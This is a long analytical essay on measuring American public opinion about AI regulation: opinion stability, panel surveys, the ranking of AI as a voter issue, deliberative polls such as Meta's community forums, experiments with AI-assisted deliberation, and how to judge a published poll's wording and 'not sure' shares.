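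However, averaging would also raise stability if most people were guessing and only a minority had opinions. Suppose 40 people in 100 have a fixed view and take the same side on all five questions, while the other 60 toss a coin each time. Each question then has a reliability of 0.4, and the average of the five has a reliability of 0.77, as before, even though 60 of the 100 people have no opinion.

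Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, also note that averaging reduces random noise whether it comes from the questions or from the opinions themselves. To tell these sources apart, researchers can check who gives stable answers. Vague questions should make nearly everyone's answers less stable, whereas missing opinions should mainly affect the answers of people who know little. Ansolabehere and colleagues had found only a modest difference between people with high and low political knowledge, averaging 0.15 in the correlations, which seemed to suggest that the questions were the problem.

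Freeder and colleagues sorted people by whether they knew which party or candidate was on which side of each issue, arguing that general political knowledge was the wrong thing to measure. On economic scales made from four questions, people who identified the sides correctly on all four in both interviews had an average correlation of 0.82 between their two scores, compared with 0.34 for those who got none right. They estimate that only about 20 to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

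They don't claim that knowing the parties' positions makes people's views stable, since people may copy their party's positions or may learn them because they already care. They also found moderately stable views on "easy" issues, such as abortion, among people who didn't know the parties' positions.

Their evidence seems stronger than the argument from averaging alone, and it suggests that opinions on AI rules may be especially loosely held. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute found Democrats and Republicans only one to six points apart on its main safety questions. If the parties don't take clearly opposite sides, they give their supporters little guidance on what to think. Most AI rules are also harder to have a gut feeling about than abortion, although a data centre near someone's home might be an exception.

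### Asking the same Americans twice

The best direct evidence on AI comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and interviewed 1,241 of them again in June and July. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the United States, 0.55 for new data centres in their area, and 0.66 for how often they had used AI in the past month. Forecasts of AI's impact were therefore nearly as consistent as answers to a factual question about personal use. The forecast figure covers only 1,089 people, presumably because it leaves out those who were unsure.

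Many people can change their answers even when correlations are this size. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) analyses a survey that asked people in 3,712 American households how much financial risk they would take, and asked them again two years later. The correlation between their answers was 0.47. Of the four possible answers, 41% chose a different one the second time, though only 7.5% moved by two steps or more. Annenberg's respondents probably changed less, since the correlations were higher and the surveys were only about four months apart.

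Freeder and colleagues call views moderately stable when the correlation between answers given at different times reaches 0.70, and none of Annenberg's questions reached that level. But each correlation was based on a single question. If people's true positions on data centres didn't change, a combined score from five equally reliable questions would have had a correlation of about 0.86.

Some positions on data centres clearly changed. Opposition rose from 49% to 61%, and all of the rise was in strong opposition, which went from 31% to 44%. Strong feelings don't guarantee a stable opinion. People chose the ends of the scale more often for data centres than for AI's impact, yet their answers about data centres were less consistent.

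The share saying that the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in the first survey and 68% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Annenberg did not publish a correlation for this question, and the totals alone do not show how many people changed their answers. If both samples represent the same population, the share who said "too little" both times could be anything from 33% (65 + 68 − 100) to 65%.

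The same problem applies to the Pulse surveys by Rethink Priorities, which track American views on AI and other causes. The first wave surveyed nearly 4,900 adults between July and September 2024, and the second surveyed about 5,600 between February and April 2025. The share who worried about AI "only a little bit" fell from 41% to 37%, while the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 27% to 29%. Rethink Priorities estimates that a randomly chosen person from the second wave had a 51% chance of being more worried than one from the first, where 50% would mean no change. The chance was 59% when the comparison was with April 2023.

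Views on broader statements were also steady. In the second wave, on a scale from −3 to +3, average agreement was 1.2 that AI poses significant danger and −0.3 that its development should speed up. People who agreed with one statement about risk tended to agree with the others, even when one of them played down speculative dangers in favour of ethical problems such as bias. Acquiescence does not seem to explain this pattern, because it would also have made the same people agree with faster development, and they tended to disagree. Many respondents therefore seem to have leaned generally towards or against caution.

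Rethink Priorities compared totals between waves, not the same individuals' answers. It planned a third wave for later in 2025 but does not appear to have published any AI results from it. A series of six surveys, two months apart, does track how the same people use and view AI. IWM Tübingen's *AI Trends Wave3 Survey* is the questionnaire for the third survey, but the results don't appear to be public.

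Totals have also changed since the second Pulse wave. In 2026, Gallup found that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025.

### Counter-arguments and costs

A pollster can test how firmly people hold an opinion by giving supporters of a policy the best case against it, giving opponents the best case for it, and asking both groups again. Suppose 70% support a policy, 20% oppose it and 10% are unsure. If 15% of the sample then drop their support and 8% drop their opposition, 55% are firm supporters and 12% are firm opponents. Challenging only the supporters would make any policy look less popular than it is. TechNet's surveys on preemption repeated their main question after a series of arguments, but they were not a test of this kind because most of the arguments favoured the sponsor's side.

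Pollsters have more often tested whether people would accept a drawback. In a Gallup survey described by Vigers and Lall in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% wanted AI to develop as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% must therefore have considered an American lead important and still chosen rules over speed.

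Other pollsters mentioned China directly. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which about eight in ten voters favoured careful development and two in ten favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters by the firm Change Research, in which a majority chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China as a result. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, although they were more opposed than other voters. The firm had found a similar majority in March 2025, when the stated drawback was that American companies would become less competitive.

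This is fairly strong evidence that most Americans don't drop their support for safety rules as soon as they hear of a cost. But none of these questions specified how long the delay would be or what Americans would lose if China took the lead. Gallup's respondents could also choose to "maintain" rules without being told what the rules were, and Vigers and Lall note that the survey didn't ask which ones people wanted to keep. Respondents favored safety by a much smaller margin in Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment. Careless answers probably explain part of the difference, but 80% may still overstate how often safety would decide a choice between actual policies.

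Evidence on how many people would accept job losses in return for safety is weaker. The closest test was Bold Decision's poll on SB 1047, but its description of the bill was too one-sided for the poll to measure this.

A better question would name a specific drawback and vary its size at random, for example a delay of six months or five years to new AI tools for diagnosing cancer. Even then, people may say they would accept a drawback that they wouldn't accept in practice. Many of Battiston and colleagues' respondents offered to sign a petition and then didn't.

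### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

AI remained a low priority for American voters in 2026, even as its importance grew. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked it 29th of 39 issues but found that its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that voters' leading concerns before the November midterms were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. An AP-NORC survey also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

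People can give AI a low priority even when they believe it is extremely dangerous. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. Only about 2% thought extinction likely and named AI, so most of the people who named it were probably worried about something other than extinction.

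The title's "don't care" overstates the result. A person may think extinction is likely but distant, or believe that voting can't prevent it. They may also be giving a casual answer about extinction that they would never act on. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

A ranking can also understate concern about AI, because someone who fears losing a job to it may choose "the economy". In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States, and found that respondents ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. The researchers argue that people see AI as part of these other problems. They had an interest in finding hidden concern, since two of them work for the Seismic Foundation and the paper sets out how to mobilise the public on AI risk, but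 the categories do overlap.

People can hold settled opinions on issues that are a low priority for them. But because AI is a low priority, a politician who ignores the 80% who want to keep safety rules may lose few votes. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls had long shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans was not clear until it happened.

### Opinions still forming, or firm values and vague policies

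On one reading of this evidence, public opinion on AI is still forming. Jerusalem Demsas, editor of The Argument, said in a discussion of its June poll that "nothing is stable or stagnant". The growing opposition to data centres and the shift among young adults support this reading, as do the low priority people give AI and the lack of clear party positions to guide them.

On the other reading, most people have firm general values, such as caution and distrust of companies that police themselves, but only vague views on governance mechanisms. In the Gallup survey, 97% agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules. When respondents could choose more than one rule-maker, though, 54% chose the government and 53% chose companies working together. 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests, and 48% wanted the government to. Eileen Yam, a researcher at Pew, told the careers organisation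 80,000 Hours that Pew takes care to ask the public about "high-level attitudes". Even so, around 20% of respondents answer "not sure" to some of its questions.

The second reading fits the results on regulation better, since majorities have favoured caution across different years, wordings and stated costs. It fits the results for young adults less well, because their basic judgement of whether AI does harm or good shifted by 11 points in a year. It also depends on the same people making up the majority each year, which nobody has shown.

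Researchers could test both readings by asking the same panel several questions about a general goal, such as caution, and several about a mechanism, such as licensing. If people have firm values and vague policy views, their scores on caution should be much more stable than their scores on licensing. If opinion is still forming, both should be unstable at first and steadier in later interviews. Annenberg kept 93% of its respondents between the two surveys, so it could run this test by adding a few questions to its next survey.

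## Asking people after they have learned and deliberated

If opinion on AI policy is still forming, pollsters can wait for it to settle or try to find out early where it might end up. Several methods try to do the latter by giving people information, time to think and sometimes a discussion with others before asking for their views. The results estimate what the public would think under those conditions, which most voters will never experience.

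Whether that estimate is useful depends on the decision. A party that wants to know how voters would react to a licensing bill next week needs their current opinions, even if they are hasty. An official with two years to design a licensing system may care more about whether people would accept it once they knew how it worked.

### Rating the consequences, then choosing

The information-choice questionnaire gives people information but no discussion. Respondents work through it alone:

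1. They read about a problem that a policymaker has to solve.
2. They read what experts expect each possible solution to lead to.
3. They rate each of those consequences as good or bad.
4. They judge each solution as a whole and choose between them.

Dutch researchers used the method to study carbon capture and storage (CCS), which traps carbon dioxide before it reaches the air and buries it. In *Informed public opinion in the Netherlands*, respondents acted as policymakers who had to meet the country's energy demand in 2030 while halving its carbon dioxide emissions. Their options were wind, biomass, nuclear power, two forms of CCS and two ways of using energy more efficiently.

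CCS was a good test case because few Dutch people knew anything about it. In the first study, researchers gave 995 people all the information that experts considered necessary for a well-informed opinion. According to *Informed and uninformed public opinions on CO2-capture and storage technologies*, they also gave 327 people a traditional questionnaire, to see how they judged the technology without that information. A 2006 report on the project, de Best-Waldhober and Daamen's *Public perceptions and preferences regarding large scale implementation*, calls the uninformed answers "pseudo-opinions" in its full title. These are much the same as non-attitudes. CATO2's *Informed public opinions on CO2 mitigation options in the Netherlands* sums up the earlier research, describing uninformed opinions on CCS as unstable, easily changed and therefore no guide to what people would think later.

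*Informed Public Opinions on CO2-Capture and Storage Technologies* (de Best-Waldhober, Daamen and Faaij, 2009) concluded that people would probably accept large-scale use of each of the six CCS options they had read about. In *Informed public opinions on CCS in comparison to other mitigation options* (de Best-Waldhober, Daamen and colleagues, 2011), 971 people chose between seven ways of cutting emissions, and they were less positive about CCS than those in the earlier study. The alternatives offered therefore affect people's answers even when they are well informed, and the same would have been true of the AI Policy Institute's questions that asked people to choose between a ban and guardrails.

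A hypothetical AI version could ask how the government should reduce the risk that a new model helps someone make a biological weapon. Suppose a respondent rates each consequence of two policies from −5 to +5. For government testing, they give +4 to keeping some dangerous models from the public, −2 to getting useful models three months later and −1 to taxpayers paying for the tests, for a total of +1. For a liability law, they give +3 to compensation for victims, +1 to avoiding delay and −5 to having no check before harm happens, for a total of −1. If they then choose the liability law, researchers can see a mismatch that an ordinary question would miss because it records only the choice. Either some consequences mattered more than the respondent's ratings reflected, or the list left something out, such as distrust of the government.

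The ratings also make respondents consider every consequence on the list, including those that wouldn't have come to mind in an ordinary poll.

The Program for Public Consultation's surveys, which give respondents briefings and arguments from both sides, closely resemble this method, but respondents don't rate the consequences one by one. The program's 2024 briefing presented benefits of AI, such as detecting tumours earlier, before the concerns.

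The program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports on a survey of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. The survey asked about AI programs that make important decisions about people in areas such as healthcare, housing and banking. Of the respondents, 79% wanted these programs to pass a government-run test before use, 78% wanted the government to be able to audit them and require repairs, and 74% wanted companies to tell the government how they had trained them. The Program for Public Consultation reports that support for the test was 81% in 2024.

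Majorities supported these specific governance mechanisms even after seeing counter-arguments. But respondents gave no opinion before the briefing, so we can't tell whether the information changed anyone's mind. The text also compared the rules to the testing of new drugs, a familiar and fairly reassuring example. People who want tests for a program that rejects mortgage applications may feel differently about testing the most powerful general-purpose models.

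### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll adds discussion. James Fishkin, a political scientist who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed the method in the 1980s. According to *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), it aims to show what a small but representative sample of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly.

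The organisers begin by surveying a random sample about a list of policy proposals. Participants then receive a balanced briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, and discuss them in small groups with a moderator. Each group draws up questions, which a panel of experts who disagree with one another answers in front of everyone. At the end, participants take the same survey again. In the online events described in *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a discussion agenda typically contains three to six proposals, and people rate each on a scale from 0 to 10 or choose "no opinion".

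For America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll, NORC recruited 526 registered voters by sampling addresses at random. According to *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), the briefings covered immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy.

A good deliberative poll also has a control group, which answers both surveys but doesn't attend. Opinions can change between the surveys because of the news, or because the first survey made people think. Subtracting the controls' change removes these influences:

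> effect of the event = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

Subtracting the control group's change can make a large difference. At a 2023 forum on chatbots, American participants rated the idea that chatbots should use people's past conversations without informing them. Their average rating fell by 0.97 points on the 0–10 scale. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, estimate that the event itself lowered the rating by 0.595 points. The average among the controls, who hadn't deliberated, must therefore have fallen by about 0.37 points, nearly 40% of the participants' drop.

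Citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries also bring together ordinary people, often chosen at random, to hear experts and discuss an issue. But they end by writing recommendations together, while participants in a deliberative poll each fill in a questionnaire and don't have to agree. An assembly can propose a rule the organisers never thought of, but it is less useful for estimating how much of the wider population would support that rule.

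### What people have deliberated about

Most large deliberations on AI have been Stanford deliberative polls, several of them in partnership with the technology company Meta. These four show the range of subjects:

| Event | Participants | Subject | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Community Forum, October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Chatbots | Principles for how chatbots should behave |
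| National Deliberation on AI Policies, October 2025 | 202 across the United States and 52 in Colorado | Colorado's AI law | Legal duties for companies |
| Meta Community Forum, November 2025 | 319 in the United States and about 250 in India | AI glasses | What the glasses may record, and who should decide |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 in the United States and India | AI agents, which act on a user's behalf | Principles and some safeguards |

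Only the Colorado event took its proposals from a law. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists topics including consumer rights and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use AI systems to make decisions about people, for example in housing or healthcare. The control groups had 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. The Colorado group had only 52 people, which gives a percentage a margin of error of almost 14 points even if the sample is perfectly random.

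The 2023 forum asked its participants about 38 proposals, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) used the same method for AI glasses. The figures below show how American participants changed their answers. They are not adjusted for any change in the control group, and the remaining answers fell between support and opposition.

| Proposal | Support, before → after | Oppose, before → after | No opinion, before → after |
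|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbots, 2023** | | | |
| Use past conversations without informing the user | 44% → 34% | 36% → 52% | 10% → 4% |
| Use them if the user is informed and can delete them | 67% → 78% | 12% → 9% | 11% → 3% |
| **AI glasses, 2025** | | | |
| Glasses decide for themselves when to record | 18% → 16% | 55% → 73% | 13% → 4% |
| Glasses record only when the user directs them to | 73% → 86% | 9% → 3% | 10% → 2% |
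| No rules on use in public | 36% → 24% | 48% → 65% | 8% → 0% |
| Governments decide how people may use them in public | 32% → 39% | 49% → 46% | 11% → 3% |

In every row, the share without an opinion fell, which can make a change look more like persuasion than it is. Opposition to glasses that decide when to record rose by 18 points, but support fell by only 2. The rest of the increase matches falls in the middle and "no opinion" groups, so most of the new opposition apparently came from people who hadn't taken a side.

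Support for letting governments decide how people use the glasses in public rose by 7 points, but the average rating rose only from 4.05 to 4.25, which could be due to chance.

Deliberation also left some confusion about what the proposals meant. After the glasses forum, 68% wanted people to decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, based on social norms, while 65% opposed having no rules. At least 33% of participants must have held both views. They may have counted social norms as rules, or wanted personal choice within legal limits.

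The 2023 forum seems to have had a modest effect on average opinion. Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in each of the four countries, and 30 of the 144 results were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about seven. In the United States, 4 of the 36 were significant, when chance would produce about two. The American groups were too small to reliably detect effects much below half a point on the 0–10 scale, so deliberation may have had many small effects. But on most of these proposals, an ordinary survey would have given roughly the same average as one taken after a weekend of discussion.

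Chang and colleagues argue that the opinions that didn't shift also deserve attention, because participants kept them after hearing the counter-arguments. That is a fair point about individuals who gave the same answer twice, but a steady average is weaker evidence that participants kept their opinions, because people could have moved in opposite directions, as they did in Converse's interviews.

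In the Industry-Wide Forum, Meta worked with Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured using AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to those if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completed an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. These findings are useful to product designers but provide little evidence of what people think about licensing, audits or who should be able to shut down a model.

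*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports a deliberative poll about specific uses of AI in public services: moving refugees to new areas, a welfare-to-work programme and parole decisions. Participants generally became more supportive of using AI in these decisions after learning about the cases. The study had a control group, which makes it stronger evidence than surveys showing only that people who know more about AI tend to like it more. But it measured support for using AI, and someone can support a use while wanting strict rules for it.

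The best-known American assembly on AI is the 2023 Public Assembly on High Risk AI. Baobao Zhang, who had run the 2018 survey with Dafoe, organised it with the Center for New Democratic Processes. According to Brookings, it brought together 40 randomly selected US residents online over eight days. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub reports that they were paid, heard from experts, and discussed how to assess risks and hold people accountable in uses of AI such as healthcare, web search and face recognition. In *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (2024), Zhang presents the project as an alternative to letting a few powerful people make decisions about AI behind closed doors.

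Belgium also held a citizens' panel on AI during its 2024 presidency of the Council of the European Union, and the panel wrote recommendations for policymakers. Votes in groups of this size are poor estimates of national opinion. A random sample of 40 people has a margin of error of over 15 points, so even a vote of 25 to 15 would not establish which side had a majority in the country. The recommendations and the reasons for them are more informative than the vote count.

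### Objections to deliberative results

A briefing works like a very long survey question, so it can have all the same wording problems. Meta's forums are an obvious place to look for them. The Stanford lab lists ten national groups that took part between 2023 and 2025, and in all ten the share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose, by 1 to 12 points. Arnesen, Tai and Serban also note in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that deliberative polling can make people more optimistic about AI. A critic could reasonably ask whether a forum run with an organisation that campaigns for a pause in AI development would have had the same effect.

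Comparison with the control group can't settle that, because it measures the effect of the event as it was run, not of one with a different briefing. Organisers instead ask outsiders to check the materials. For the Industry-Wide Forum, these included academics and non-profit organisations such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. The results also include changes that a technology company might not welcome, such as the growing opposition to using people's conversations without their knowledge. Some participants may also have become more optimistic because they had tried a chatbot, rather than because of the briefing. In 2023, the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 60% to 71% between the two surveys.

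A better test would give randomly chosen groups different briefings, perhaps one edited by supporters of a policy and another by opponents. If both groups ended up with similar views, it would be hard to attribute the result to the briefings.

Organisers also set the agenda. All 38 proposals in 2023 concerned how chatbots should deal with their users, so nobody could vote for pre-release testing or a pause. Participants can write questions for the experts, but doing so doesn't add proposals to the final survey.

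But the public can help set the agenda. In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into technology, consulted 1,000 Americans about the risks of AI. Its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* explains that OpenAI had agreed to consider and respond to the findings. According to a transcript published by PDIS, a Taiwanese government innovation team, the survey's participants set the agenda for an online deliberative forum. The organisers still picked the general subject, but setting the agenda gave participants much more influence than responding to a list of finished proposals would have.

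Attendance is harder to fix. The 2023 forum recruited from YouGov's opt-in panels. In the United States, 4,082 people took the first survey and 1,357 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 968, and 393 came. If they had invited everyone interested and the same proportion had come, about 13 or 14% of those surveyed would have attended. Weighting can correct the balance of age, sex, education and race, but it can't replace the views of people who are unwilling to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

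Chang and colleagues describe the participants as highly representative. Before the event, the American participants differed significantly from the controls on only one of 36 proposals, but in Germany the two groups differed on 13. The American comparison could also miss a bias, because the organisers drew the controls from people who had expressed interest. If interested people think differently about AI from everyone else, both groups will share that bias. Comparing participants with the roughly 2,700 Americans who weren't interested would be a tougher test.

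Better recruitment can reduce the problem, as in America in One Room, which started from a random sample of addresses. Research cited by Anthis, Burke and colleagues found that more people are willing to deliberate than is commonly assumed, and that dissatisfaction with ordinary politics motivates some of them.

Changes of opinion may also fade when people go home. The Stanford lab says the Industry-Wide Forum aimed to capture informed opinion that could provide "durable steers" for the technology. A second survey straight after an event can't show whether the changes last. That would take a third survey of participants and controls several months later, to see whether the gap between them had closed.

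How much fading matters depends on how the result is used. A jury's verdict still has value even if jurors later forget the evidence, and an official could likewise use a considered judgement people made with the facts in front of them. But if a campaigner cites the result as a forecast of public opinion next year, fading would make that forecast less reliable.

The most basic complaint about deliberative polls is that they describe a public that doesn't exist. Hardly any voters have spent a weekend questioning experts on AI, and politicians have to win the votes of those who haven't. Even if a national debate happens, people will hear slogans and be swayed by party loyalties instead of reading vetted briefings, so their opinions may end up different from those the poll found.

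Supporters of these methods can accept all of that, as long as they don't present the result as current opinion. A summary of the Dutch research published by the US Department of Energy calls the informed ratings an indication of *potential* support for CCS. The objection also has less force when the averages before and after a deliberation are about the same, as on most of the proposals that Americans discussed in 2023, because the result then describes the existing public fairly well too.

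### Online events and AI participants

People can join an online deliberation without travelling, and software can do some of the moderator's work. Stanford's platform manages the speaking queue, prompts quiet participants to speak, intervenes when people are rude and moves the group through its agenda. These features respond to a long-standing criticism that people with more status or confidence dominate discussions.

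An AI moderator may also discourage people from taking part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) found that people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be of lower quality. The effect was larger among those who saw greater risks in AI. This could bias the results of a forum on AI, because some of the most worried people would stay away.

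AI can also help people prepare. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants reflected on a policy with an AI's guidance before discussing it in groups. The gap between the most extreme opinions in these groups shrank by 0.56 points during the discussion, compared with 0.45 after a fixed preparation exercise and 0.37 in the third condition. Opinions moved in the same overall direction in all three conditions, which suggests that the AI didn't steer people to one side. However, more agreement isn't necessarily an improvement, since people can converge on a poor answer.

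Talking to an AI seems to have some of the same effects as deliberating with other people. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six AI models about a policy topic or, in the control group, about travel. The policy topics covered 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, including the 2023 chatbot forum. Conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average and tended to move opinions in the same direction as the deliberative polls had, while conversations about travel did not.

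But the deliberative polls had also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on the 0–10 scale, while the AI conversations produced no clear change. Perhaps people learn similar facts from a chatbot and a briefing, but have to meet their political opponents before their views move closer together.

Replacing the participants with a language model works worse. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used one to recreate a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers based each simulated citizen on a real person's survey record and had them debate in 83 groups of six. The simulation matched neither the real participants' starting opinions nor the way those opinions changed.

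*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 746 people divided a budget between AI safety priorities in three ways. In the first, the person joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other members of the public. In the second, an agent interviewed the person and then spoke for them in the discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the person and wrote the budget.

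Most people preferred to take part themselves, and they changed their views more when they did. But having an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation.

Before involving real people, Anthis and colleagues ran nearly 6,000 discussions between agents that represented simulated people. They scored each outcome by adding up the differences between the budget a simulated person wanted and the one the group chose, halving the total and subtracting it from 100. Someone who wanted to split the money 40/30/20/10 in a group that chose 25/25/25/25 would score 80, because the differences add up to 40. Agents brought the group's budget closer to what their person wanted when instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact figures. Speaking later also helped, and the choice of AI model made a difference. If this happens with real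 people too, those who know how to instruct an agent will have more say than everyone else.

Anthis and colleagues had first asked the simulated people to write a policy on governing large groups of AI agents. They were so easily satisfied that the discussions ended at the first opportunity, so the researchers switched to budgets to create real disagreement. A budget shows which goals people would give up for others, but the participants were dividing money between broad priorities rather than judging a licence or a shutdown rule. Since everyone else in the discussion was an AI, the experiment is better evidence about the method than about what the public would decide.

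### Using deliberation to write a better survey

Weekend deliberations among a few hundred people and questionnaires answered by a few thousand have different strengths, so researchers can use one to improve the other. The Collective Intelligence Project did something like this with AI agents. *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* announced both the project's partnership with the Industry-Wide Forum and a new round of Global Dialogues, the project's international survey.

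The discussions show which considerations people raise when they have time to think. In the glasses forum, these included cheating at school, the consent of bystanders and help for people with poor sight. A researcher could use such considerations as the consequences listed in an information-choice questionnaire. The Dutch researchers relied on experts to decide what respondents needed to know, but experts may overlook something that matters a great deal to everyone else.

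A split-sample experiment can then test whether a consideration also matters to people who have not deliberated. Participants in the Industry-Wide Forum were more open to AI agents handling money if a user had to approve each action. A pollster could ask 3,000 people about an agent that makes bank transfers, and tell a random half that the user must approve each one. A sample of that size could detect a difference of about 5 percentage points. If mentioning approval made no difference to support, its appeal in the forum may have depended on the discussion or on the kind of people who attended.

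The same approach can help explain why deliberation changed a result. Suppose 60% of an ordinary sample support licences for the most powerful AI models, but only 45% of a forum's participants do so afterwards, and the transcripts show that many worried that small companies could not afford a licence. The pollster could add one sentence about that cost to the question for half of a new sample. If support fell to 47% in that half and stayed at 60% in the other, the cost alone could account for most of the change. If it stayed near 60% in both halves, the pollster would have to look for the cause in the rest of the briefing, the discussion or the people who chose to come.

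## Judging a published poll and comparing several

Most people who rely on polls about AI policy did not help design them, and first see a single percentage in a headline. For example, on 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Judging how much such a figure shows usually takes some reading and very little arithmetic.

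### From the headline to the question

A reader with only the headline figure can work through these steps:

1. Find the toplines, the document that gives each question's full wording and results.
2. Read the exact question and the ones before it.
3. Note which answers people could choose and how many were not sure.
4. Find out who paid for the poll and who wrote the questions.
5. Check who the respondents were and how the pollster recruited them.
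6. Look for questions that the pollster asked but didn't report.
7. Compare the result with polls by other organisations.

Good toplines make the first three steps easy. In the toplines for a September 2025 poll, AP-NORC (2025), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, names the funders, gives the interview dates and notes that half the sample saw the answers to a question in reverse order. It also lists people who said "don't know" separately from those who skipped the question. If a pollster publishes no toplines, a reader can't check whether the headline matches the question.

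Quinnipiac's headline left out the words "even if it slows down AI development" from a question about requiring companies to meet safety standards, which 9% of people opposed. Those words make the result more impressive, since people supported the standards after hearing of a drawback. But as Quinnipiac describes it, the question did not specify who would write the standards or any penalty for breaking them. If the questions came in the same order as the results, people had also just been asked how important it was to establish guardrails for AI, and 91% had said very or somewhat important. Opposing safety standards after that answer might have felt inconsistent.

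The poll's other headline figure, 73%, combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially" threaten human survival. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% could reasonably be somewhat concerned. In The Argument's poll a few months earlier, only 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

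News reports can also change the meaning of a poll result. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, reported that nearly eight in ten people favoured "slowing or stopping AI development altogether". Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, and 47% chose slowing down while 30% chose stopping powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated. A hurried reader could easily think that most Americans wanted to stop AI altogether.

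### What the "not sure" share can do

Two September polls on how President Trump was handling AI seem to conflict. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 31% of adults approved in an AP-NORC poll. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026), an Associated Press story about the same poll, adds that 67% disapproved. *Trump and AI* (2026), the toplines of an online poll of likely voters, shows 19% approval and 52% disapproval. Trump therefore did 12 points better in AP-NORC's poll if judged by approval, but 15 points worse if judged by disapproval.

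Approval was 31% in AP-NORC's poll of adults and 19% in the other poll, of likely voters, mainly because 29% of the likely voters said they were not sure, whereas only about 2% of AP-NORC's respondents gave no opinion. Among people who took a side, approval was 32% (31/98) in AP-NORC's poll and 27% (19/71) in the other. The remaining 5-point gap could come from chance, from the difference between adults and likely voters, or from people who took a side only when "not sure" was missing or harder to choose.

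A middle option can cause a larger discrepancy between polls. Gallup found in 2026 that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good to society, 52% thought it did equal amounts of both, and 9% thought it did more good. Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives and reported no middle answer; 53% expected more harm, 34% expected more good, and 13% had no opinion. If the two questions had otherwise been the same, 14 of the 52 percentage points in Gallup's middle group would have moved to "more harm", 25 to "more good" and 13 to no opinion. Harm led by 30 points in Gallup's poll and by only 19 in Quinnipiac's, even though Quinnipiac's share for harm was 14 points higher.

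### Sponsors and missing questions

A sponsor can influence a poll through the subjects it picks, the wording and the choice of results to publish. Even so, sponsored polls don't always show more support for the sponsor's views than other polls do. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Half of the 1,502 registered voters surveyed thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of adults in an AP-NORC poll later that month.

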